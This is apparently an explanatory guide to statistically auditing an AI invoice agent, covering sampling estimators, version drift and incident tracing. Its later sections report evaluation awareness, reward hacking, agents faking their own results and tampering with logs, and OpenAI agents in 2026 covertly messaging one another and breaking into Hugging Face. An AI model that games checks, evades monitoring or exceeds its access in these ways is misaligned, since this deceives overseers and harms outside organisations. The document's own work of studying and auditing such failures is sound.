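A person can inspect a random sample while an AI checker reads everything. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sets of verdicts:

**estimate = error rate in the sample + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample)**

The weight λ (lambda) determines how much the AI verdicts affect the estimate. If λ is zero, the company ignores them, and if it is one, the company takes the AI's overall flag rate and subtracts the average overcount found in the sample.

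Suppose the AI flags 6.8% of all 10,000 invoices. The clerk inspects a random 500 and finds 12 wrong, or 2.4%, but the AI had flagged 40 of those 500, or 8%. The sample has a larger share of flagged invoices than the full month, so 2.4% is probably too high. With a λ of one, the estimate falls to 1.2%. That correction is too large, because only 28% of the invoices this checker flags actually contain errors. A λ of 0.26 gives a more reasonable estimate of 2.1%.

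*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance, even if the AI is biased. A good weight makes it more precise. The table applies the precision formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to the invoices. It assumes a 2% error rate and 500 random inspections in which the clerk catches every error. The margins are approximate and are given in wrong invoices per month.

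| AI checker | Margin with λ = 1 | Margin with the best λ | Inspections needed for that margin without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | ±123 | 500 |
| 95% detection, 5% false alarms | ±198 | ±107 | 660 |
| 80% detection, 1% false alarms | ±108 | ±90 | 930 |
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | ±48 | ±47 | 3,480 |

A checker with a 5% false-alarm rate makes the estimate worse if the company gives its verdicts full weight, and improves it only slightly at the best weight. With this checker and the same 500 inspections, the Rogan–Gladen correction would be even worse, with a margin of error of about ±220. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is, in general, more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

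In practice the company has to estimate the best weight from its sample, which contains only about ten errors. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can give a worse estimate than the human verdicts alone. The AI's verdicts help only if their correlation with the human ones exceeds a threshold that rises as the sample gets smaller. For data that follow a normal curve, the threshold is 1/√(*n* − 2), or 0.04 with 500 human verdicts and 0.19 with 30. Rare errors don't follow that curve, so these numbers are only a rough guide. In a test on human preferences, reported in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the AI agreed only weakly with people and the tuned method improved the estimate marginally.

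The method also relies on the human verdicts being correct. If the clerk still misses 30% of errors, combining her verdicts with the AI's gives a precise estimate of 1.4%, which the company must again divide by 0.7 to get 2%. She should inspect this sample more slowly than usual so that she misses fewer errors.

How the clerk draws her sample also affects the interval. Suppose she inspects 500 invoices by opening all 20 from each of 25 suppliers. Errors tend to cluster by supplier, and if the correlation within a supplier is 0.2, her sample provides only about as much information as 104 invoices chosen at random from the whole set. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the ordinary intervals as unreliable when cases are related like this, and offers a version that allows for it. The clerk can still inspect more of the invoices for which the AI's confidence is low,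 as long as every invoice has a known chance of selection and she weights the results accordingly. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes several methods of this kind.

### Counting what two reviewers both find

If nobody has measured a detection rate, two reviewers can provide one for each other. Suppose two clerks separately inspect the same 1,000 invoices. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. The second clerk found 6 of the first clerk's 12, which suggests that she finds half of all errors. Her 10 are then half of the total:

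**total errors = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20**

Together they found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations from the number of marked animals they catch again. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, reports that Harlan Mills brought the method to software by planting artificial defects, and that S. L. Basin later replaced the planted defects with a second tester.

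With lists this short, the estimate is very rough. An overlap of six is compatible with any total from 16 to about 40, so between zero and about 24 errors could remain. When the lists don't overlap, the basic formula divides by zero. A common adjustment avoids this but can mislead. In an AI-assisted review described in *Context Engineering* (2026), one reviewer found nothing and the other found 12 problems. The adjusted formula estimated a total of 12, which implies that no problems remained, but a reviewer finding nothing is not evidence of that.

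The method also assumes that an error one clerk misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Suppose the 1,000 invoices contain ten more errors that neither clerk can recognise, such as payments on convincing forgeries. The clerks' lists and the estimate of 20 would not change, but 14 errors would remain instead of 4.

Errors don't have to be invisible to cause this. Take 100 errors, of which half are easy and half are hard. Each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 50 in all. They have 41 in common, mostly easy ones, so the formula gives 50 × 50 / 41, or 61. Since they have found 59 between them, only two errors seem to be left, when there are really 41. The large overlap looks like thoroughness, but it comes from both reviewers finding the same easy errors. (Reviewers with different specialities can produce the opposite mistake, because their lists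 overlap too little.)

Briand and colleagues checked the method against inspections of requirements documents by NASA software professionals in 1994 and 1995. They knew how many defects each document contained and could try every combination of reviewers. The typical estimate was too low, and with fewer than four reviewers no version of the method was accurate enough. With four or five, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others typically came within 5% to 16% of the true number. For the NASA specifications, the known defects were those that surfaced later in development, so the real shortfall may have been larger.

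El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, were more optimistic about pairs of reviewers, but their evidence came from simulations, and they say the method works well when its assumptions hold. Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, wrote that studies up to then had shown the estimates to be "far too unreliable". An overseer with two reviewers should treat the result as a probable minimum.

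A team can easily afford more than four reviewers if they are AI models, but the models may all miss the same errors. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten AI models on 95 known security flaws in software, with four passes each. Together, the forty passes found 84 flaws, and none found the other 11. The best model found 65 in its four passes. On average, a single pass found 68% of what four passes found, which would be about 44 flaws for this model. If its passes had missed flaws independently, four of them would have found about 87. AI systems had originally discovered all 95 flaws, so the test doesn't cover flaws that no AI system has ever found.

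### What to report

The company's finance director needs more than "2% of invoices are wrong". For the clerk's monthly sample, a useful report would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 7 errors in 500 invoices drawn at random; estimated error rate 2%, with about 193 wrong invoices uncorrected |
| Interval | 80 to 425 wrong invoices in the month, allowing for chance in both the sample and the seeding test |
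| Detection rate | 70%, from 28 of 40 seeded errors, all of them wrong totals |
| False alarms | None counted, because a colleague confirmed every error |
| Not covered | Invoices the agent never processed, forged invoices, and harm visible only in the agent's record |

If an AI checker supplied the verdicts, the report should also give the checker's false alarm rate and say whose work the company used to measure the checker's accuracy. Fiedler recommends publishing these rates with intervals, and making a weaker claim when the rates look poor instead of choosing the formula that gives the most favorable result.

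The last row matters because no formula can correct for a kind of error that the checker never detects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders and an AI judge that grades its conversations. In one batch of 100 rounds, the judge's automatic gate flagged nothing, but people reading the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. The judge was good at noticing problems within a single reply, such as an invented statistic, but regularly missed problems that ran across several replies, such as the agent losing track of the customer's cart. Its scoring guide covered intent, brand voice and personalisation, but had no category for keeping track of an order.

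Reviewers may also find only one error in an item that has two. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), AI auditors reviewed records of financial agents' work that contained exactly two planted defects. Depending on the auditor and the type of task, they reported just one defect in 62% to 100% of cases, and both in no more than a third. A detection rate measured on invoices with a single seeded error would therefore be too high for an invoice with both a wrong total and a wrong bank account. If the clerk corrects only the total and approves the payment, the money still goes to the wrong account.

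## Whether inspected work represents the rest

If the clerk draws 500 of September's 10,000 invoices at random, they can represent the other 9,500. The finance director usually also wants to use the sample to decide whether the agent should keep working, which treats September's invoices as evidence about October's. That inference holds only if the agent, its instructions and its work stay the same.

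Suppose the vendor replaces the agent's model three-quarters of the way through the month, and the error rate rises from 1% to 5%. The first 7,500 invoices contain 75 errors and the last 2,500 contain 125, for the usual total of 200. The clerk finds seven errors in her sample and correctly reports a 2% error rate for the month, but the agent is now making errors at a rate of 5%, so 500 of the next month's 10,000 invoices are wrong.

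Sorting her sample by version could have given her some warning. About three of the seven errors she found would be among the 375 invoices from the old model, and four among the 125 from the new one. Four errors are too few for a good estimate (the new model's error rate could be from about 1% to 11%), but they are a good reason to inspect more.

A clean record is just as easy to misread, because even 352 error-free audits of the old model give the company little evidence about the new one.

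### What an update changes

The best data on how far error rates carry over between model versions come from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, such as deceiving the user about tool use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, nine of the rates stayed within a factor of 1.5 and the other eleven changed by at least that much. The old version's rate is therefore a reasonable first guess at the new version's, but it is often inaccurate.

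Researchers made better forecasts of a new model's behavior by taking real conversations with an earlier model, having the new model write the next reply, and grading the result. When the rate of a behavior later changed by at least a factor of 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Most of that error came from differences between the test set-up and the live one.

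The invoice company can do the same with payments switched off. It already has the right answers for invoices the clerk has checked, so she only needs to look at those where the new version gives a different answer. The test should use the same text reader and supplier files as the live system.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of old cases and a fresh set of unfamiliar ones. It also proposes measuring change by the share of requests where two successive versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering or passing the case to a person. This measure would not detect a new version paying the wrong amount where the old one paid the right amount, because both chose to pay. A company using it should also compare the amounts.

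Suppose the two versions differ on 12 of 300 old invoices. The new version corrects six of the old version's errors but makes six new ones. The error rate is unchanged, but the clerk's list of troublesome suppliers is out of date.

Some of those differences may be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of GPT models from March and June 2023 in which repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. The company can't interpret a 4% difference between versions until it has run the old version twice and compared the results.

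*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) suggests that no signal is likely to reliably pick out the invoices a new version will get wrong. One signal worked fairly well on programming problems for one update of the Qwen models and much less well for the next. Checking a fresh random sample doesn't require such a signal.

The company may not even know about an update, because a provider can point the same model name to a newer version without telling anyone. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes a test of ChatGPT-5 that was repeated two months later under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have changed its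 systems without notice, but one failed test could also be ordinary variation.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends staying on one exact model version where the provider allows it, and rerunning tests even after a minor update. As its title suggests, a sensible-looking edit to the instructions can do harm. If the company tells its invoice agent to ignore subtotals, the agent may start to misread invoices from a supplier that prints "subtotal including tax" above the amount due. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates changing the model and the instructions together as the riskiest kind of update, and recommends testing each change separately first.

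### New work and rare cases

The agent can stay the same while its work changes. Suppose suppliers start sending credit notes, which reduce what the company owes, and the agent pays them as if they were bills. The company could not have predicted this error from years of good results on invoices.

Williams and colleagues measured a milder version of the problem. Forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 when based on recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 when based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024.

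A sample can miss rare cases even when nothing has changed. If three in every hundred errors are very expensive, the agent makes about six such errors a month, and a 5% sample has only a 26% chance of containing any of them. Williams and colleagues point out that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. A sample large enough to catch such errors reliably would cost too much, so the company should inspect every payment above a certain size and every change of bank details.

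Dodge's plan returns to full inspection when the clerk finds an error. Each of these changes should trigger the same return before anyone has found one:

| What has changed | What goes back to full inspection |
|---|---|
| The model, or a tool such as the text reader | All invoices |
| The instructions | All invoices, starting with the kind the edit was meant to fix |
| A new supplier layout or type of document | Only the new kind |
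| An error of a kind nobody has seen before | Invoices that could share its cause |

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for new model versions. The organisation must suspend the agent, discard the old baseline, and reinstate the agent only after it passes a new validation. That is reasonable for an agent that moves money, but checking a single day's 500 invoices would use up the clerk's time for the month.

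If the vendor still offers the old version, the company can introduce the new one gradually. It gives the new version 500 of the month's invoices, drawn at random, and the clerk inspects every one before payment. She would find about seven errors if the error rate were 2%, and about 17 if it were 5%. The old version handles the other 9,500 invoices, and the clerk doesn't sample those that month.

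### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A sample can also mislead if the agent works more carefully when it detects signs that someone will inspect the result. Researchers have measured a good deal of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined an experimental training run. The run was part of the development of OpenAI's o3 model and took place before any safety training. The researchers used alignment tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave, for instance by falsifying a log. Over the run, the share of these tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

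A follow-up from OpenAI, *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), explains that the run hadn't trained the model on such tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability. OpenAI also checked real use for a broader habit of reasoning about how someone grades or monitors the work. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of coding conversations inside the company and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies.

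Models recognise far more tests when asked directly. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) put a similar question to 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*, using 746 records of tests and real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. The researchers regard these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, though that assumes the models answer honestly.

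*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant result for ordinary work. It tested whether models could tell real coding sessions from simulated ones on the same kinds of task. The models were close to chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. However, in scenarios designed to tempt a model into sabotaging safety research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. Models seem to recognise a test more from a strange task than from the simulation itself.

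Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test, mentioning it, and acting on it. The evidence on acting is mixed:

- *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), named after people's tendency to behave differently under observation, altered models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken their awareness of a test. Safety-related behaviour changed, but by different amounts and in different directions across models.
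- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a later experiment that added or removed statements about being tested from models' reasoning. This had at most a small effect on their answers.
- *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that models write differently when told that someone is observing them, which is some way from making fewer mistakes.

None of these studies measured error rates in routine office work. They give good reason to distrust an agent's score on invented test cases, especially odd-looking ones, but are much weaker evidence that an agent handles real invoices differently when a clerk might read them later.

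### Drawing the sample after the work is done

The company can avoid part of the problem by choosing its 500 invoices after the agent has finished. Suppose it instead chooses them before the agent starts and labels them "for review". If the agent gets 0.5% of the labelled invoices wrong and 2.1% of the others, the company would estimate from its sample that there were 50 errors in the month, when there were really about 200.

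If software draws the sample at random after the agent has finished, no invoice is labelled for inspection while the agent is working on it. A general statement that the company carries out audits may affect the agent's work, but it affects inspected and uninspected invoices alike, as does any other influence. The sample therefore represents the month's work even if the agent is sensitive to signs of inspection.

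A random sample represents work done while the agent's instructions mentioned audits, so the results may no longer apply if the company removes that statement. Random selection also doesn't help find errors that the clerk or an AI checker can't recognise.

### How inspection deters people

The chance of an inspection can lead human workers to do better work, even when nobody ends up inspecting it. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Their expected loss depends on both the chance of conviction and the punishment.

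Suppose a human contractor processes the invoices and can save time by not opening the purchase orders. If cutting this corner gains the contractor *g*, and getting caught costs *L*, inspection deters it when

**f × s × L > g**

With *g* = 1, *L* = 20 and a detection rate of 70%, *f* must exceed 1/14, or about 7%. At the clerk's 5% sampling share, the expected loss is 0.7, which is less than the gain of 1, so the contractor still benefits from cutting corners. The company could change that by inspecting 8% of the invoices or raising the penalty to 30. Inspecting 8% would correct few errors directly, but it could deter the contractor from cutting corners on any invoice.

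If deterrence depends only on the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty, the company could inspect one invoice in a thousand and make the penalty about 1,430 times the gain. Becker shows that this would minimise the cost of enforcement if offenders were indifferent to risk. But he also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction deters more than the size of the punishment. In his model, this would mean that offenders like risk. Juries may also be reluctant to convict when the penalty is severe, and a manager may hesitate to dismiss someone for failing to open one purchase order.

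Inspection is more likely to catch faults that persist or recur. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls a year and spots 80% of the faults in them. The auditor has a 32% chance (0.4 × 0.8) of catching a particular fault in one year and about a 69% chance over three. Even with a 5% sample, a contractor who cuts corners on 50 invoices has an 83% chance of being caught at least once.

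So far the company has inspected a fixed share of invoices. In an *inspection game*, the inspector also decides whether to inspect. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains the odd result that each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. Suppose an inspection takes the clerk six minutes and catching a cut corner saves the company 590 minutes. Inspecting saves time overall only if the contractor cuts corners on more than 6/(0.7 × 590), or about 1.5%, of invoices. If the contractor does it less often, the clerk stops inspecting, and the contractor starts cutting corners again.

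The game is in equilibrium when the contractor cuts corners 1.5% of the time and the clerk inspects 7% of the invoices. Doubling the penalty to 40 halves the inspection rate but leaves the corner-cutting at 1.5%. The company can avoid this outcome by committing to inspect a set share of invoices and keeping to it even when the clerk finds nothing for months. The model assumes fully rational players, which real clerks and contractors are not.

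Economists have also asked which claims to verify when checking is expensive. Robert Townsend's 1979 work on *costly state verification*, cited in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), considers someone who owes a payment that depends on an outcome only they can see. In the standard contract, the other party accepts a full payment without an audit but verifies a claim that the outcome was too poor to pay in full. For the contractor, this means checking claims that excuse the contractor from work, such as "no purchase order exists".

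### Does an AI agent have anything to lose?

The invoice agent has no wages, job or reputation. If the company finds an error and does nothing to the agent, *L* is zero, and no amount of inspection will deter it. The agent also gains no free time by skipping purchase orders. If it does skip them, it is probably because its training favoured answers that looked complete.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to AI by moving the rewards and penalties into training. It calls a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only if training makes that behaviour more likely, so the model doesn't have to weigh its chances. A worker model does a task, a second model decides whether to audit the work, and training rewards or penalises both depending on the result. The condition for deterrence is much the same as for the contractor,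 and heavier penalties for the worker again have the side effect of weakening the case for auditing.

To test whether deterrence carries over to AI, researchers trained small models to write and check computer programs, changing the rewards as training went on. The method reduced confidently wrong answers by up to 52%. When they trained only the model that wrote the programs, it learned to decline almost every problem. The results suggest that deterrence can carry over during training, at least where someone can test whether the answer is right.

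A company that rents its agent usually can't retrain it. It can correct the instructions, restrict the agent's access or switch to another product. It can also write an error limit into the vendor's contract and enforce it with the clerk's random sample, so that the penalty falls on a party with something to lose.

Training a system on audit results can teach it to look right to the auditor instead of doing the work properly. OpenAI's follow-up includes a test that tempts a model to falsify a log. Misbehaviour on this test fell from 95.2% of cases at the end of the experimental run to 0.7% in the released o3, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

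A developer should keep some audits out of training and make them more thorough than the rest. Suppose an invoice agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% on the checks used in training. If a clerk then redoes a separate random sample of its work using the original invoices and purchase orders and finds that 1.8% are wrong, the agent has mostly become better at making its work look correct.

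## Tracing and correcting errors once one is found

Sending the supplier who complained in December the missing $1,000 takes the clerk a few minutes. Finding out how many other invoices the agent has underpaid in the same way, and preventing more, takes longer. The work has eight steps:

1. Stop the source. The company holds the agent's unsent payments, at least those to this supplier, and copies the record before anyone changes it.
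2. Confirm the error. The clerk compares the payment with the original invoice, because the supplier might be wrong.
3. Find when the fault began.
4. Search for further cases.
5. Correct each one, or compensate for it if nobody can undo it.
6. Tell those affected, including anyone inside the company who relied on the wrong figures.
7. Change the process, for instance by adding a rule that the payment must equal the net price plus tax.
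8. Check that the change worked.

Stopping the work comes before confirming the error because a pause usually does little harm and is easy to reverse. OpenAI adopted a similar order after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Under the new rules in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

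A company sometimes has to tell the people affected before it has finished investigating. If an agent has changed suppliers' bank details, the company should warn the suppliers the same day. Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, while it was still working out the effects on its customers. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes what followed: a detailed timeline on 27 July, later edits to the stated length of the attack and the description of the datasets, and a correction on 30 July about which third parties had been involved. An early notice is likely to need corrections, so it should separate what the company has confirmed from what it suspects.

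### Finding when the fault began

If someone can write the fault as a rule, software can find when it began. The company can search all its old payments for any that equal the tax on the invoice, and the earliest match is the first error. If only a person can recognise the fault, the clerk needs a way to find the first error without reading everything.

Suppose a reviewer has 10,000 invoices in the order the agent processed them. The first is sound and the last shows the fault. She opens one in the middle. If it is sound, the fault began later, and if it isn't, the fault began there or earlier. Either way, she has halved the range. By repeating this, she can find the first wrong invoice in at most 14 steps, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384.

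Opening one invoice per step works only if the fault affects every invoice once it has begun. If it affects only half of them, one sound invoice is weak evidence that the fault hadn't begun, so she has to open a small batch at each step. If the fault affects a share *p* of invoices, the chance that a batch of *k* shows no sign of it is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, as with a run of clean audits.

In the table, this chance stays below one in 1,000 at each step, assuming she recognises the fault when she sees it. She stops halving the range when it is about as short as a batch, then reads everything left in it.

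| Invoices affected once the fault begins | Batch at each step | Invoices opened in total |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 14 |
| 50% | 10 | about 110 |
| 20% | 31 | about 290 |
| 2% | 342 | about 2,000 |

The method therefore works well for frequent faults but poorly for rare ones. If the agent misreads only one supplier's layout, the clerk can list that supplier's invoices separately, so that the fault is frequent within the list. If there are 200 of them and nearly all are wrong after the layout changed, she needs about eight steps. She can also start with suspicious dates, such as the day the vendor updated the model.

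Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of search to find when faults began during AI training. They trained a small language model on scores from an AI judge, which graded its answers against a written guide, or rubric. They also added a bonus for a superficial feature, such as praising its own answer or using certain words. In six of eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its score kept rising while the quality of its answers stalled or fell. Because they controlled the bonus, they could tell when this change began and use that date to test detectors that weren't given this information.

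Their own detector was an AI agent. It compared answers from early and late in training, guessed what had changed, counted how often the suspicious feature appeared, and then tested points closer and closer to where the feature took hold. Its estimates of when that happened were off by a total of 120 training steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors looked at 16 evenly spaced points, each in isolation, and missed the fault entirely in three of the six runs. Without earlier answers for comparison, an answer that ends by praising itself may look harmless.

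Of those 120 steps, 82 came from a single run, in which the model gradually began arranging its answers in three parts. This fault began anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on how strictly one defines it. In another run, the range was only four steps wide. A fault that spreads gradually has no exact start, so a company should search for further cases from the earliest plausible date. Each of these runs had one deliberately planted fault, but real faults may overlap.

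The search can date a fault's start far too late if the fault stops and starts again. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another in May, although the company hadn't meant them to communicate. Repairs on 5 and 6 July interrupted this, but agents had found a new way by 8 July. A search that tested 7 July might have found nothing and dated the start to 8 July, almost two months late. Testing a few more dates well before the apparent start makes this mistake less likely.

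### Where to look for further cases

An agent's errors tend to cluster, because the same awkward input can cause the same mistake every time. The Accio Team's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) describes the training of Occamy-1.0, a fairly small model for office tasks. The team audited 4,352 runs for reward hacking and confirmed four cases, all from repeated runs of one task.

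The audit had three stages. First, fixed rules flagged known tricks and oddities, such as a high score after very little work. A reviewer then judged each run in the context of its task, and every suspicious run got a second, independent review. Finally, the team compared the most serious verdicts with the raw record of tool calls. It confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the score, and marked cases with missing evidence as unknown.

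The Accio Team blames defects in the tasks and test software more than any deceptive strategy by the model. Some tasks required work the agent could not do, such as interpreting an image without a working image service, and the agent could earn credit for making up a plausible answer. Correcting only the four runs would have left the faulty task in place to produce more like them.

However, four cases from one task amount to a single finding. The team also uses confirmed cases to improve its first-stage rules, so the audit gets better at finding familiar tricks than new ones. This could explain some of the clustering.

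OpenAI has stronger evidence of clustering. Its agents were taking a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks. No model had solved 198 of them (22%) in the company's own trials. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An overseer looking for misconduct should therefore start with work that the agent couldn't do as instructed. At the invoice company, that might mean unreadable scans and invoices without purchase orders.

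The clerk should start with the invoices most like the one with the known error and then widen the search. Suppose the supplier has sent 150 invoices since its layout changed, and the agent got 100 of them wrong. A random 150 from the whole month would contain about three errors. She can then check suppliers with similar layouts, followed by a random sample of everything the same version of the agent processed. If that sample contains more cases, the cause goes beyond the layout.

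She also has to trace the error's effects on later work. An underpayment distorts the supplier's balance and the company's cash forecast, and it may be labeled correct in a set of examples used to test the next agent. The Accio Team had a similar problem when selecting tasks and runs for training. A task that agents could pass only by cheating might still have some recorded passes, so it could enter the training data and reinforce the cheating.

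Searching old work has an advantage over the original check because people now know what to look for. After the break-in, OpenAI searched the reasoning and outputs of millions of past runs and found that several kinds of cheating had increased during training. OpenAI says hindsight made them easier to recognise.

The company should also make sure its tools will analyse the evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face first gave its attack logs to two of Anthropic's models, which refused to analyse them because they contained real attack commands. It then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Testing the tools on an old incident log would reveal this problem before an emergency.

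### How long incidents went unnoticed in 2026

The table lists incidents from 2026 in which AI agents or models acted outside their limits. It counts the OpenAI episodes separately because people found them in different ways.

| What happened | Date of the act | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in training left messages for one another | From 12 May | An internal team noticed around 26 May | August |
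| OpenAI agents took control of an internal software store | 26 June to 4 July | Automatic alerts on 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI told the software's maker about the vulnerability on 6 July |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| Cheating increased in the training behind those agents | Before the break-in | OpenAI's look-back review, after 20 July | August |
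| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Incident involving Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Government told on 10 September |
| Incident in a test of Google's Gemini | May | By September | Confirmed in September |

Automatic alerts were the fastest way to find a problem, with a delay of one day in June. But they didn't find the most serious incident, a break-in that Hugging Face detected itself. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

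OpenAI's own investigation began two days later, after an alert about its agents' behaviour inside its network. That behaviour was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI discovered its responsibility for the attack while investigating something else. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident the next day.

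The overseer therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents, and needed the victim's records to do so. An overseer whose agents can reach outside systems should give outsiders an easy way to report trouble, and should compare those reports with its own logs.

Anthropic's disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of its three breaches and nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that one company's disclosure led others to search their old records. For the Anthropic, Medicare and Gemini incidents, the dates alone don't show whether a routine check, a look-back review or an outsider found the problem first.

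In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the incident and the notice to the government, and at least ten of them came after the discovery. A company can shorten the delay between discovery and notice by deciding beforehand whom to tell and how soon.

The table probably understates the delays, because it can't include incidents that nobody has found. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, has documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

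### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August working out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

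The researchers worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 logs of individual agents, which included the agents' written reasoning. They could follow an idea from one agent to the next by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The logs gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for single actions, so the researchers estimated those and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

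OpenAI first supplied about 285 logs, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for studying the attack but poorly suited to estimating how many agents used the board without joining the attack. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 logs chosen by a simple search for any use of the board, some of which were in the first set.

METR then tested the new set by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the logs for the action that wrote each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its logs were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the logs contained a bit over 90% of it. Any overseer could run a similar test. The invoice company, for example, could draw 100 payments at random from its bank statement and look for each one in the agent's record.

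Some questions remained open because the agents interfered with the evidence. In about 7% of the logs, an agent successfully faked the result of one of its own actions, as a small test of whether it could deceive the scoring software. METR found no larger forgeries but couldn't rule them out, since a good forgery might leave no trace. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. That report is hard to reconcile with METR's finding.

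The message board is also uncertain evidence. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained enough access to edit or delete messages. METR considers significant changes unlikely because the attempts it saw had failed.

The two organisations also describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI presents the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked, because they believed it would reject a correct answer obtained in the wrong way. The software made no such check. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions would remove only the motive OpenAI describes, whereas removing the impossible tasks should weaken both.

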